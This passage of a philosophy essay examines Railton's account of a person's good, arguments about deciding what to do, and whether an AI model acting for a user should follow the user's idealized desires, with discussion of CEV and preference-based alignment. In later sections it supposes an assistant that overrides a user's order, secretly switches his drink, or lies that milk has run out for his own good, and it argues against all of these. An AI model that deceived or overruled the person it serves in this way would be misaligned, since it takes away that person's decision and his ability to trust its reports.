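Williamson could deny that rival properties exist. A naturalist can hardly do so, since what the woman would want after years with other temperaments is an ordinary psychological fact. A non-naturalist can deny it more easily. William FitzPatrick doubts that we have any idea what a rival to value would be. Sarah McGrath, in a 2025 article on Clarke-Doane's work, suggests that normative properties may have no rivals, just as some philosophers think that consciousness has none. Eklund, in *The Normative Pluriverse* (2020), argues that even if rival properties exist, it is far from obvious that anything could have them.

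Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to hold that there are few properties but that normative ones are among them. But Clarke-Doane mainly answers that the argument doesn't need rival normative properties, because people would still have to decide whether to consult the one normative property there was. The philosopher Simon Blackburn wrote, "For any fact, there is a question of what to do about it." Before helping a drowning child, a person needs to know that the child is drowning, that they can help and that the child will otherwise die, but they don't need to know that helping would be good. Likewise, Lonnie can decide to drink once he knows that he is dehydrated and that clear fluids will help.

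These examples show that people can decide well without thinking about goodness, but not that someone who knows what they ought to do has a further question to answer. Clarke-Doane needs an example of someone who knows what they ought to do, has no rival standard in mind and is still intelligibly undecided.

Williamson's most direct reply would be that knowing what one ought to do is the same as having settled what to do, so there is no gap between them. Clarke-Doane asks what "settled" means here. If it describes a factual relation between knowledge and decision, there is also a counterpart relation, twin-settling, and the woman can ask whether to settle or twin-settle. If it expresses a commitment, the regress stops, but then a commitment rather than a fact closes the question.

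The appeal to twin-settling looks like the weakest step in Clarke-Doane's argument. Anyone who gives this reply thinks nothing remains to be asked once the woman knows what she ought to do, and Clarke-Doane assumes the opposite by asking her to choose between two kinds of settling. The problem for the reply is that the woman seems to know that she ought to stay as she is without having decided to. A defender of the reply could say that she doesn't really accept that she ought to stay until she intends to. But then accepting it involves more than believing a fact, which is close to what Clarke-Doane set out to show.

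### Whether the question makes sense

Christine Korsgaard asked what justifies the claims that morality makes on us. Parfit complained that this amounts to asking "Ought I to do what I ought to do?", which has an obvious answer. Risberg (2023), in *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, agrees that the answer is trivial but thinks that people who ask such questions are trying to express something else.

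Risberg adapts an example from Michael Zimmerman in which a doctor, Jill, has to choose one of three drugs for a patient. An adviser tells her that she objectively ought to give drug A, which would in fact be best, that she subjectively ought to give drug B, which she believes to be best, and that she "prospectively" ought to give drug C, which her evidence favours. Jill replies that she wants to know which "ought" really counts. Telling her which one most doctors follow would not answer her question. If the adviser says that one of them is the right one to follow, "right" is ambiguous in the same way, because it is objectively right to follow the objective "ought" and subjectively right to follow the subjective one. Risberg calls this the tie-breaking problem.

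Many philosophers would break the tie by asking what Jill ought to do all things considered. Risberg replies with a case that involves no rival standards. Suppose that you can prevent great suffering by telling a lie but that, all things considered, you ought to tell the truth. You might tell the truth because you ought to, lie anyway, or remain unsure. All three reactions are comprehensible, so you can know what you ought to do all things considered and still be undecided.

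For a similar case about a person's good, suppose that Lonnie's life would go better for him the more time he spent alone copying out numbers, and that he knows this. He might start copying, decide to ignore his own good, or hesitate. A critic could object that we are only imagining that someone has attached the word "good" to copying, not that copying is good for Lonnie. This is a reasonable suspicion, but Moore's followers can't easily make this objection, because they think that the meaning of "good" leaves open which things are good. They should therefore be able to suppose that copying numbers is good.

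Risberg concludes that we should separate judgments about what people ought to do from the question of what to do. The judgments are beliefs, which can be true or false, while a person answers the question by forming an intention. When Jill asks which "ought" she ought to follow, she is expressing indecision in words that suggest a question of fact. Her question is therefore genuine but has no true answer.

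Some philosophers suspect that the question of what to do concerns a fact that no language can express. Clarke-Doane answers that we could still name the inexpressible proposition, and that a person unsure whether it was true would go on deliberating as before.

McGrath defends the idea that facts can settle questions about what to do. According to Clarke-Doane, McGrath points out that facts about what will happen settle what to expect. Someone who knows it will rain tomorrow doesn't also have to decide whether to expect rain. Clarke-Doane replies with the example of a person who doubts *modus ponens*, the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q". The rule fails in a logic that allows statements to be both true and false, so this person could accept the premises and still wonder whether to draw the conclusion.

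That reply shows little about McGrath's rain example. A simpler reply is that knowing it will rain already includes expecting rain, because expecting something is a way of believing it will happen. An intention is not a belief about what is good, so the example doesn't show that knowledge of value could include a decision.

McGrath also suggests that deliberation may start from the underlying reasons, such as Lonnie's dehydration, and end in a decision. Normative theories would then explain why certain acts are the things to do, much as linguists describe the rules of grammar without telling people how to talk. Clarke-Doane objects that this would make the study of value no more practical than psychology. Railton might not mind that comparison, since he justifies the notion of a person's good partly by what it explains.

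### Norms that come with being an agent

Constitutivists hope to find norms that nobody who acts can question. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) describes two versions of their view. Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself as an agent, while David Velleman holds that action aims at making sense to the person who acts. If acting commits a person to a norm, it seems pointless for them to ask why they should follow it.

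David Enoch objected in 2006 that a person could still ask why they should be an agent. He imagined a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks whatever feature gives rise to the norms of agency. He compared agency to chess. Chess players aim at checkmate, and that aim determines which moves are correct. But if the building is about to collapse, a player has no reason to make the correct move and should leave. Enoch concluded that the rules of chess have authority over someone only if they have a reason to play, and the norms of agency only if they have a reason to be an agent. He argued that constitutivists can't supply that reason.

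Korsgaard answers that people have no alternative to acting, because choosing not to act is itself an action. Silverstein replies that people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. Having to act to leave agency doesn't make it inescapable, just as having to do something to leave an office doesn't make the office a prison. A better answer, from Velleman and Luca Ferrero, is that someone who asks for reasons is already engaged in practical reasoning. Silverstein develops this answer by distinguishing agents from shmagents, who stand outside practical reasoning. An agent can sensibly ask whether to remain one, for instance when choosing between a local and a general anaesthetic, and the norms of agency may recommend the general one. But Silverstein argues that it makes no sense to ask from outside practical reasoning what one's reasons are.

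This is a fairly good defence against Enoch, but it doesn't tell the orderly woman which idealization to follow, because she will be an agent whether she stays as she is or changes. Velleman's aim might favour staying, since acting in character is easy to make sense of, but her character is what she doubts. A constitutivist could try to derive a more specific norm from agency. Risberg would then repeat the argument about lying, since a person might learn that the rules of agency forbid a lie that would prevent great suffering and still wonder whether to tell it.

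### What a non-natural fact could offer

Carlsmith's *The despair of normative realism bot* describes an imaginary robot whose values assume that an envelope is sealed in a platinum chest in the middle of Mount Everest. A paper inside the envelope ranks all the worlds that the robot's actions could create, and the robot tries to bring about the highest-ranked one it can. It treats any desires it has only as evidence of the ranking.

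Then the robot learns that the envelope probably doesn't exist. It doesn't fall back on its desires, because it considers only what would be written in the envelope. It may get stuck, or it may act on the small chance that the envelope exists, because no action ranks above any other if there is no envelope. Carlsmith has met philosophers who take the second approach to the possibility that nothing matters.

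Carlsmith accepts that a mind could work like this but doubts that all human minds do. To test this, Carlsmith imagines learning for certain that only the natural world exists, and then coming across a deer with its leg caught in barbed wire. The deer wants to be free, and Carlsmith and a friend want to free it, so they do, and then go home to bandage their hands. They never seem to need a further fact that makes freeing the deer worth doing.

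The envelope example suggests that a non-natural fact would offer little to someone who cares about other things. If Lonnie wants to feel better, he can choose the clear fluids without such a fact. If Ines doesn't care about her toothache, learning that non-natural facts favour going to the dentist will move her only if she cares about doing what such facts favour. Most people probably have some general wish to do what is good or right, but that wish is another fact about their psychology.

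Carlsmith admits that imagined reactions are a fallible guide to what a person's thinking assumes, and that some people might find even a joyful world empty without what Carlsmith calls the "extra non-natural sauce". The comparison with the envelope is also a little unfair to Parfit, who thought that the deer's pain is itself the reason to free it, so nobody has to look beyond the deer for instructions. In his view, the non-natural fact is that the pain *counts in favour* of helping. He could add that the pain gives a reason even to a passer-by who doesn't care about it. Carlsmith's case doesn't refute this, because Carlsmith and the friend already want to help.

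### How far the parity goes

A naturalist can reply that non-natural facts don't settle what to do either, so this is no special fault in Railton's account. This parity reply works against critics who demand a fact that settles the decision for a person. The woman has to decide whether to ring the therapist whatever goodness turns out to be, so the demand is too strong for any theory on which judgments about value are beliefs about facts.

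It doesn't follow that non-cognitivists are right that judgments about a person's good express plans or attitudes. The orderly woman can judge that staying is good for her without planning to stay. Darwall's mother can judge that the expensive treatment would be good for her but decide to refuse it for her daughter's sake. A non-cognitivist could say that "good for" expresses a more limited attitude, such as wanting something for a person out of concern for them. But Risberg mentions a well-known problem for such views. Lonnie can be almost certain that the fluids are slightly good for him, or only fairly confident that they are very good for him. His judgment can vary both in confidence and in how good he takes the fluids to be, whereas a desire seems to vary only in strength.

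Risberg's divided view avoids this problem because it is non-cognitivist only about the question of what to do. Railton could accept it and still treat a person's good as a matter of fact. Risberg also suggests why people deciding what to do so often ask what they ought to do. They may not have noticed that the two questions differ, they may be curious, and they usually want to do the right thing. Most people also want their lives to go well, so facts about their good usually help them decide.

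The parity reply is weaker against critics who ask for authority. Clarke-Doane grants for the sake of argument that people really ought to do certain things and have most reason to do them, and claims only that knowing this doesn't settle what to do. So a non-naturalist can still say that Ines has a reason to see the dentist and makes a mistake if she ignores it, while Railton may have to say that she makes no mistake. Clarke-Doane could answer that she avoids a twin-mistake by staying at home. This shows that she could accept that she is making a mistake and still have to decide whether to go, but it doesn't show that she isn't making one.

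Critics have to say what kind of authority they mean. McPherson and Plunkett take seriously the possibility that several equally good notions of authoritative normativity pick out conflicting norms. A critic could argue that one notion is better than the others, or that the norms don't deeply conflict. Without such an argument, a fact could have authority on one notion and lack it on another, and it would be unclear which kind Railton has failed to provide. Whichever notion the critic means, Railton would still have to explain why Ines seems to have a reason to go to the dentist.

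## Why someone acting for another, human or AI, should treat the idealized desires as binding

Someone acting for Lonnie might be a friend choosing his drink, a guardian signing for his medicine, or an AI assistant placing his order. Each may know what Lonnie-Plus, his informed counterpart, would want for Lonnie and still ask why that gives them a reason to act.

Railton's explanation of normative force doesn't show why someone acting for another should treat the idealized desires as binding. He requires only that a person's good be able to engage that person. A+ has to imagine having to live A's life, but the waiter who brings Lonnie's drink doesn't have to live Lonnie's life. On the instrumental conception of reason, the waiter has a reason to heed Lonnie-Plus only if doing so serves one of the waiter's own ends.

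Other people can have a reason to promote A's good that A lacks. If the young smoker's sister cares about his old age, she has a hypothetical reason to help him stop, even if he doesn't care about it himself. But unlike him, she needs permission to throw away his cigarettes.

An argument that Lonnie's assistant should follow Lonnie-Plus might run as follows:

1. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids.
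2. The assistant is acting for Lonnie.
3. Anyone who acts for a person ought to do what that person's informed counterpart would want for them.
4. So the assistant ought to get Lonnie clear fluids.

Railton's definition does not support step 3. Step 3 is also a strong claim, since a want that binds an agent is more than one consideration among many. Support for it might come from care for Lonnie, his having delegated the choice, respect for his choices, or the way the assistant was built by its makers.

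### Care for the person

A friend would probably say that they look after Lonnie's good because they care about him. Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, distinguishes caring about a person from merely wanting their good. Someone could come to want Lonnie's recovery without caring about him, either on a whim or because they associate it with other things they want, which is how John Stuart Mill thought people can come to want money for itself. If Lonnie stayed ill, this person would be disappointed, while a friend would be sad for him.

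Darwall compares the reasons that come with care to those that come with having an end. Someone who has an end must either take the necessary means or give up the end, but this demand doesn't show that the end is worth having. Darwall thinks a friend who tired of Lonnie on the third day of his illness would still have a reason to help, whereas if care worked just like having an end, the friend could lose that reason by ceasing to care. In caring about Lonnie, the friend accepted that Lonnie is worth caring about, and if he is, his good gives people reasons whether or not they currently care.

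Darwall uses the same idea to explain a kind of depression. A man agrees that an evening with friends would be better for him than sleep, but asks, without contradicting himself, why that matters and why anyone should think him worth caring for. Someone who empathizes with him will imagine how worthless he feels, but someone who sympathizes will see that he matters, and so can recognize reasons to look after him that he can't see himself.

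This view would be easy to apply to an AI assistant, because nobody would have to establish that a machine can care about anyone. But it requires a categorical reason, one that applies whatever the agent cares about, and Railton's account has no such reasons. He can say only that people have a hypothetical reason to look after Lonnie if they care about him or have some other end that his recovery serves. A company that sells AI assistants may have such an end only as long as pursuing it is profitable.

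Care also directs the friend to Lonnie's good, which may differ from what an informed counterpart would want, as in the earlier example of the mother who would refuse treatment for her daughter's sake. Darwall's article *Self-Interest and Self-Concern* (1997) makes the same point with the example of Tarzan, who gives up his birthright to spare Jane Porter unhappiness. It also cites Railton's remark that his account of a person's good is not an account of that person's "welfare".

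A naturalist can again count only what A+ would want for A out of concern for A. This deals with such sacrifices, but it doesn't settle every question for people who act out of care. In another of Darwall's examples, a novelist happily believes that his book has sold 10,000 copies, when it has sold 12. Two people who care about him could agree on every non-normative fact, which for a naturalist includes what the informed novelist would want, and still disagree about whether the illusion is good for him. The naturalist can reply, as before, that this shows only a difference between concepts. That reply defends the definition, but the two people still have to decide whether to tell him the truth.

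### Delegation

An agent who feels nothing for Lonnie may still owe him something because Lonnie asked the agent to act for him and the agent agreed. For the same reason, a solicitor has to follow an unpleasant client's lawful instructions. Delegation also comes closer than care to binding an agent, since someone who has accepted a task is not free to drop it whenever another looks more worthwhile.

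But the agent accepts the task that the actual person sets. Lonnie might say "Get me some milk", "Get me something that will settle my stomach", or "Get me whatever I would want if I knew what you know". Only the last request makes Lonnie-Plus's wants binding, and people rarely make requests like that. An agent asked for something to settle Lonnie's stomach can choose clear fluids without referring to Lonnie-Plus.

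A defender could appeal to hypothetical consent by saying that Lonnie would hand over the choice if he were informed. Fox writes in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract* (2014) that Ronald Dworkin discredited the idea that such consent binds a person in the same way as actual consent. Since then, social contract theorists have mostly used hypothetical consent to justify principles and have avoided asking how it could bind anyone. Fox tries to answer that question by explaining obligation in terms of what a person loses by undermining their practical identity, roughly their sense of who they are. Even if this succeeds in explaining how hypothetical consent could bind the person who would have consented, the assistant would still need a different explanation of why it is bound by Lonnie's.

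Hypothetical consent does seem to matter in some cases. Doctors who treat an unconscious patient ask what the patient would have agreed to, and most people think they should. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, defends the importance of hypothetical consent by separating two concerns about autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own life, and non-alienation is living in keeping with one's deep commitments. An unconscious patient can't exercise sovereignty, but her doctors can still avoid a treatment that conflicts with her deep commitments. A guardian of someone with severe dementia is in a similar position.

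Lonnie is awake and has said what he wants. Considering what he would have agreed to may help the assistant understand him, but if sovereignty is what matters, it can't replace his decision. The patient's case also supports the wants of A+ less than it seems to, because her doctors usually ask what she would have chosen with her own values and an ordinary explanation of the treatment. This is a much smaller idealization than Railton's.

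### Respect for the person's own choices

Darwall contrasts caring about someone, which involves wanting what is good for them, with respecting them. Respect involves treating them as having a dignity that limits what others may do to them, and paying attention to what they themselves value. We may rightly think that a man's habits are bad for his health and also that respect rules out putting undue pressure on him to change.

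On Darwall's account, a toddler's refusal to eat broccoli may matter only as a sign that eating it would be unpleasant or frustrating for him. Once the child is a competent adult, his will has weight of its own, and a parent who still considers only what is good for him is objectionably paternalistic. Lonnie is a competent adult, so his order for milk has weight even if the milk will make him worse.

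Someone might reply that respecting Lonnie means respecting his real aims. He wants milk partly to settle his stomach, and an assistant that ignored this would be taking his words too literally. This is a good reason to interpret his order in light of its purpose, and to check with him if they conflict, but it doesn't permit the assistant to substitute a different order. Respect for the orderly woman in Rosati's example supports even less interference, because she is still working out what her aims are.

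If control over one's life is itself good for a person, respect might be part of care. Enoch argues in a 2020 article that autonomy itself makes a life better, other things being equal, and that people live more autonomously the more control they have. A+ could therefore want A to make more of his own decisions. But if respect only meant protecting a good for Lonnie, that good could be outweighed, and an assistant could overrule him whenever the benefit to his health exceeded the small loss of control over one drink. On Darwall's view, respect limits how we may pursue someone's good, so a modest benefit to Lonnie would not be enough to justify overruling him.

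Respect therefore gives little support to step 3 of the argument about Lonnie's assistant. Respecting Lonnie means listening to him and usually siding with him over Lonnie-Plus when the two disagree.

### Building an agent to comply

Engineers might avoid the question by building an assistant that does whatever it predicts A+ would want. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) say in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that researchers usually understand it as getting an agent to obey its principal, the person the agent acts for. An engineer could put A+ in the principal's place, and the assistant would then bring Lonnie clear fluids every time.

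The assistant's design would explain why it complies but not why it should. Suppose a hotel desk has three assistants. The first is designed to do what Lonnie-Plus would want, the second to do exactly what Lonnie says, and the third to sell as much of the hotel's milk as possible. Each follows its design perfectly. If that were enough to justify what an assistant does, all three would be justified, and Lonnie would have no grounds to complain about the one that keeps recommending milk.

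A defender of Railton could say that each machine, if it can have ends at all, has a hypothetical reason to pursue the end its makers gave it. That might be true, but it would be equally true of the milk-seller. As Darwall says about ends in general, a conflict between an end and the means it requires can be a reason to give up the end.

Likewise, a servant whose upbringing makes disobedience unthinkable will carry out good and bad orders alike, and his reliability doesn't show that his master is entitled to obedience. In the terms used earlier, the training supplies motivational force without normative authority. If there is a good reason to build the first assistant rather than the third, it is something the engineers can point to, such as concern for the people who will use it or the terms on which those people agreed to use it.

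### An order for milk

Suppose Lonnie tells his assistant to order milk. From what he has said about his journey and symptoms, the assistant is 90% sure that Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink clear fluids. It could comply, advise him first, or override him and order the fluids.

If only Lonnie's good mattered, the assistant could treat this as a calculation. Let the benefit of switching the drinks be 1 if the assistant is right about Lonnie-Plus, and let the harm be *h* if it is wrong. The expected benefit of switching is then

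0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × *h*.

The expected benefit of switching the drinks is positive if a mistaken switch would do less than nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. If the assistant were certain, the expected benefit would be 1, and on this calculation it ought to switch every time.

The calculation leaves out who is entitled to decide. Lonnie's right to choose his own drink doesn't depend on the risk that the assistant is mistaken about Lonnie-Plus, so greater certainty doesn't take that right away. A doctor who is certain that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

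Railton's definition also covers only what A+ would want *A* to seek, not what A+ would want anyone else to do. Lonnie-Plus might want Lonnie to drink clear fluids but also want the assistant to carry out Lonnie's orders, because Lonnie will need to rely on it for years. Or Lonnie-Plus might want the assistant to switch the drinks without telling him. Even if the assistant were certain that Lonnie-Plus would want the switch, it would have only his hypothetical permission, and Lonnie has given a different instruction.

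The assistant can easily advise Lonnie by explaining why it suspects dehydration and mentioning that the hotel has clear drinks. This keeps to the task he set, leaves the choice to him, and serves his good if he listens. It also gives him some of the information that Lonnie-Plus has. If Lonnie then changes his order, the assistant no longer needs to appeal to anyone's idealized desires.

If Lonnie still asks for milk, the assistant should order it, because he understands the advice and the milk will probably just give him a bad night. The answer would change if he were delirious, since he would then be more like Darwall's toddler. It would also change if he had a deadly allergy to milk, in which case the assistant should at least refuse to order it. The assistant could be just as sure about what Lonnie-Plus would want in all three cases, so the answer depends on Lonnie's competence and the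 danger to him.

The 90% figure may also combine two kinds of doubt. The assistant may be unsure whether Lonnie is dehydrated, which a few more questions about symptoms could settle. It may also be unsure which of several possible idealizations should count, and those questions would not resolve that. This second doubt matters little when the choice is about a drink, but it could matter a great deal when the choice is about a career.

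### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, proposed making humanity's idealized desires the goal of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He called this goal coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). As *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) summarizes his reasoning, people's present wishes are often confused, ignorant and self-destructive, so basing such a system's behaviour on them would be a mistake. The system should instead try to work out what humanity would want if people knew more, were wiser and had more time to deliberate.

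Yudkowsky's idealization goes further than Railton's. It covers humanity as a whole, and it makes people wiser, which Railton avoids so that his definition won't be circular. Yudkowsky could be less strict because he was proposing a goal for a machine, not defining anyone's good.

In their 2013 paper *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson asked whether Rosati's and Sobel's objections to ideal advisers also apply to extrapolating one person's volition. They suggested that some versions might escape, because CEV is a way of finding out what to do, not a theory of what value consists in. This distinction helps with Enoch's question about idealizing, since a method of discovery has an obvious reason to use good information. But it makes the question of authority more pressing, because if CEV is only a method, its builders have to explain why they may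 apply its results to people who never agreed to it.

Leibo and colleagues are suspicious of the picture of society behind proposals like this one, in which a society has some deep common objective that everyone's better self would endorse, and all disagreement ultimately comes from misunderstanding. They think societies work despite disagreements that no argument will remove, because societies have ways of resolving conflict. If they are right, aiming for alignment may mean that one group imposes its values on others.

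Their worry also applies within one life. Lonnie's disagreement with Lonnie-Plus is a misunderstanding that would disappear if he knew he was dehydrated, but the orderly woman and her informed counterpart may disagree about how to live. If so, a machine that treated her reluctance as an error to correct would be taking sides.

### Norms for a good assistant

Most AI developers have relied on people's actual preferences. They show people several answers from a model, ask which is best, and train the model to produce answers that score well. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the general approach "preferentist". This approach treats human behaviour as a rough attempt to satisfy preferences, rationality as maximizing expected utility, and alignment as satisfying the preferences of one person or of many people combined.

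They begin with how a machine infers preferences from choices. The usual model gives the probability that a person makes a choice *c* as

P(*c*) ∝ exp(*β* E[*U*(*c*)]),

where E[*U*(*c*)] is the utility the person can expect from *c*, and *β* measures how reliably they choose the better option. If *β* is zero they choose at random, and as *β* grows they come closer to always choosing the best.

An assistant that applied the formula to Lonnie could become confidently wrong. Suppose that *β* times the difference in utility between milk and clear fluids is 2. The model then implies that Lonnie orders the better drink about 88% of the time, so a single order for milk multiplies the odds that milk is better for him by about 7, and orders on three evenings multiply them by about 400. But this calculation treats his mistakes as random, when in fact he makes the same mistake each time because he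 can't feel his dehydration. The second and third orders therefore add almost no evidence.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the model partly because people depart from the best choice in systematic ways. They cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that shows how hard it is for a machine to learn a person's errors along with their preferences. Even if the machine favours simple explanations, behaviour alone can't rule out that the person is trying to get what they *least* prefer. To infer what A+ would want from what A does, the machine therefore needs an assumption about which of A's choices are mistakes, and it can't get that assumption from observing A.

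They also argue that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from reasons and values. Railton could agree, since on his account Lonnie's dehydration explains why Lonnie-Plus would want the fluids. An assistant might therefore do better to attend to such facts than to predict a preference ranking, and it could then explain its advice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) makes the same criticism and traces the reliance on preferences to assumptions that AI researchers borrowed from economics. It adds that current training methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

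Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet normative standards suited to their social roles, instead of matching preferences. A narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Everyone with a relevant stake should negotiate and agree on these standards. In Lonnie's case, people might well agree that a good assistant warns him, answers his questions honestly and then does as he asks. The wants of Lonnie-Plus would then inform the assistant's advice but would not override Lonnie's decision.

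This fits the milk order better than any rule that only maximizes the satisfaction of actual or ideal preferences. It also separates care from respect, which a single measure of preference tends to blur. Darwall notes a similar confusion among utilitarians. He thinks giving equal weight to everyone's preferences makes more sense as a form of respect, or what economists call "consumer sovereignty", than as benevolence.

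But an agreed standard needs authority too. If Lonnie took part in the agreement, he has something like a contract with the assistant's makers. If he didn't, we need a reason why other people's agreement should govern what his assistant does, and saying that he *would* have agreed appeals to hypothetical consent again. Another objection, from Kazeev and Phan (2026) in *Position*, is that a negotiation may merely endorse the values the parties already hold, even if those values damage a society, as tolerance of bribery does.

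### A fixed floor and a user's own goals

Kazeev and Phan share Yudkowsky's distrust of present preferences but want to limit what even extrapolated preferences can justify. They call CEV "volitional all the way down" because its test of correctness is still what humanity would want. They think an AI system should aim at competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but only within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no preference can override. Within those limits, they leave wide room for people and cultures to differ.

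Kazeev and Phan's best argument concerns well-meant lies. A patient with inflated confidence in a treatment may follow it more faithfully, and a runner with an exaggerated idea of her chances may train harder. A system that learns only from outcomes would learn to deceive people for their own good. Lonnie's assistant, for example, might falsely tell him that the kitchen has run out of milk. Kazeev and Phan therefore bar a system from considering such deception, even if idealized humanity would endorse it.

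They justify the floor by saying that accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules help achieve almost any set of goals. This supports honesty as a general policy, but it is weak in the very case where they want the rule to hold. If the lie about the kitchen would help Lonnie, and Lonnie-Plus would approve of it, the usefulness of honesty for his goals can't explain why the lie is forbidden. They admit that a CEV agent might reach such a conclusion. Respect for Lonnie explains the prohibition better, because a lie takes the decision away from him while letting him believe he has made it.

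The floor also only partly settles how an assistant should handle Lonnie's milk order. It rules out tricking him, but not openly overriding him. An assistant that brought clear fluids instead and told him why would be accurate and honest, and would probably break no law.

Laukkonen and colleagues want AI to actively support human flourishing, but they rely on goals that users set for themselves instead of extrapolated ones. They don't assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint to extrapolate. Some users may want a system that only follows instructions, while others may choose one that helps them live up to their long-term aims. Laukkonen and colleagues call the second arrangement "consented guidance" and contrast it with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces the aims. They compare a system that gives consented guidance to a doctor or lawyer, whose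 client benefits from better judgment and keeps the final choice.

An instruction given in advance bases the assistant's guidance on actual delegation, which CEV lacks. Before his trip, Lonnie could tell his assistant to protect his health and not to indulge his cravings. When he later asks for milk, the assistant has two conflicting instructions from the actual Lonnie. The earlier one gives it a stronger case for objecting than any prediction about Lonnie-Plus would. Whether the assistant may also refuse depends on whether Lonnie meant to give up the right to change his mind, and it should probably assume he didn't unless he said so.

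The proposal is less useful to someone like the orderly woman, who doesn't yet know which of her aims should direct the others. She could choose a system that helps her think, but she can't authorize it to enforce an ideal she hasn't adopted.

### What people's choice of adviser can show

Whether people would accept advice based on their own values is partly an empirical question. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues studied it in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (November 2026) with 121 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about their values, then read eight everyday dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other, and compared replies from three AI advisers.

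One dilemma was whether to go to the birthday party of a close friend, Maya, or stay at home and prepare a work presentation. For participants who ranked kindness to others above achievement, the researchers counted going to the party as the choice that best fit their values. One adviser recommended going because being there shows care for Maya. A second recommended going because it would strengthen the participant's reputation. A third recommended staying at home because caring for Maya includes not overextending oneself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

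| Adviser | Decision | Reasons | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | Favoured by the participant's values | From the participant's preferred value | 31% |
| Decision-aligned | Favoured by the participant's values | From the competing value | 29% |
| Reason-aligned | The opposite one | From the participant's preferred value | 40% |

The reason-aligned adviser led the fully aligned one by 8.3 percentage points (p = .006) and the decision-aligned one by 10.1 (p = .002), both statistically significant differences. When participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as answering an apology, dividing a charitable donation or screening job candidates, no adviser had a clear lead, though the fully aligned one gained 12.9 points relative to the reason-aligned one.

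Participants could also choose no adviser for the new tasks, and did so in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who should draft a message, and 38% about who should act for them. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most informative because both used the same six tasks. For consulting and drafting, people with a stronger preference for one value over the other chose no adviser more often. In the drafting task, the rate rose from 16% among the third of participants with the weakest preferences to 41% among the third with the strongest.

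The researchers point out several limits. The choices were hypothetical, and participants had seen the advisers' replies to the first dilemmas but not how they would handle the new tasks. So the shift between the two parts of the study may not be due to the advisers' greater power to act. The questionnaire also measured general values, not what each participant would have decided, so some people who chose the reason-aligned adviser may simply have agreed with its recommendation.

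None of the advisers represented A+ either, since the researchers built them from people's actual answers to a questionnaire and added no information about those people's lives. Even if participants had compared perfect reports of what their informed selves would want, their choices would have shown only which advice appealed to them, and people can find bad advice appealing. So no rate of acceptance would refute Railton or show that anyone ought to follow A+.

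Acceptance matters more if an agent's authority comes from delegation, because the person's permission is then part of what gives the agent a right to act. A hypothetical survey answer isn't permission, but it suggests what people would permit. Park and colleagues conclude that an AI system's alignment with someone's values doesn't give it permission to act for them. Some participants would consult an adviser about a task but wouldn't let it act, and a more accurate model of their values wouldn't by itself give the adviser permission.
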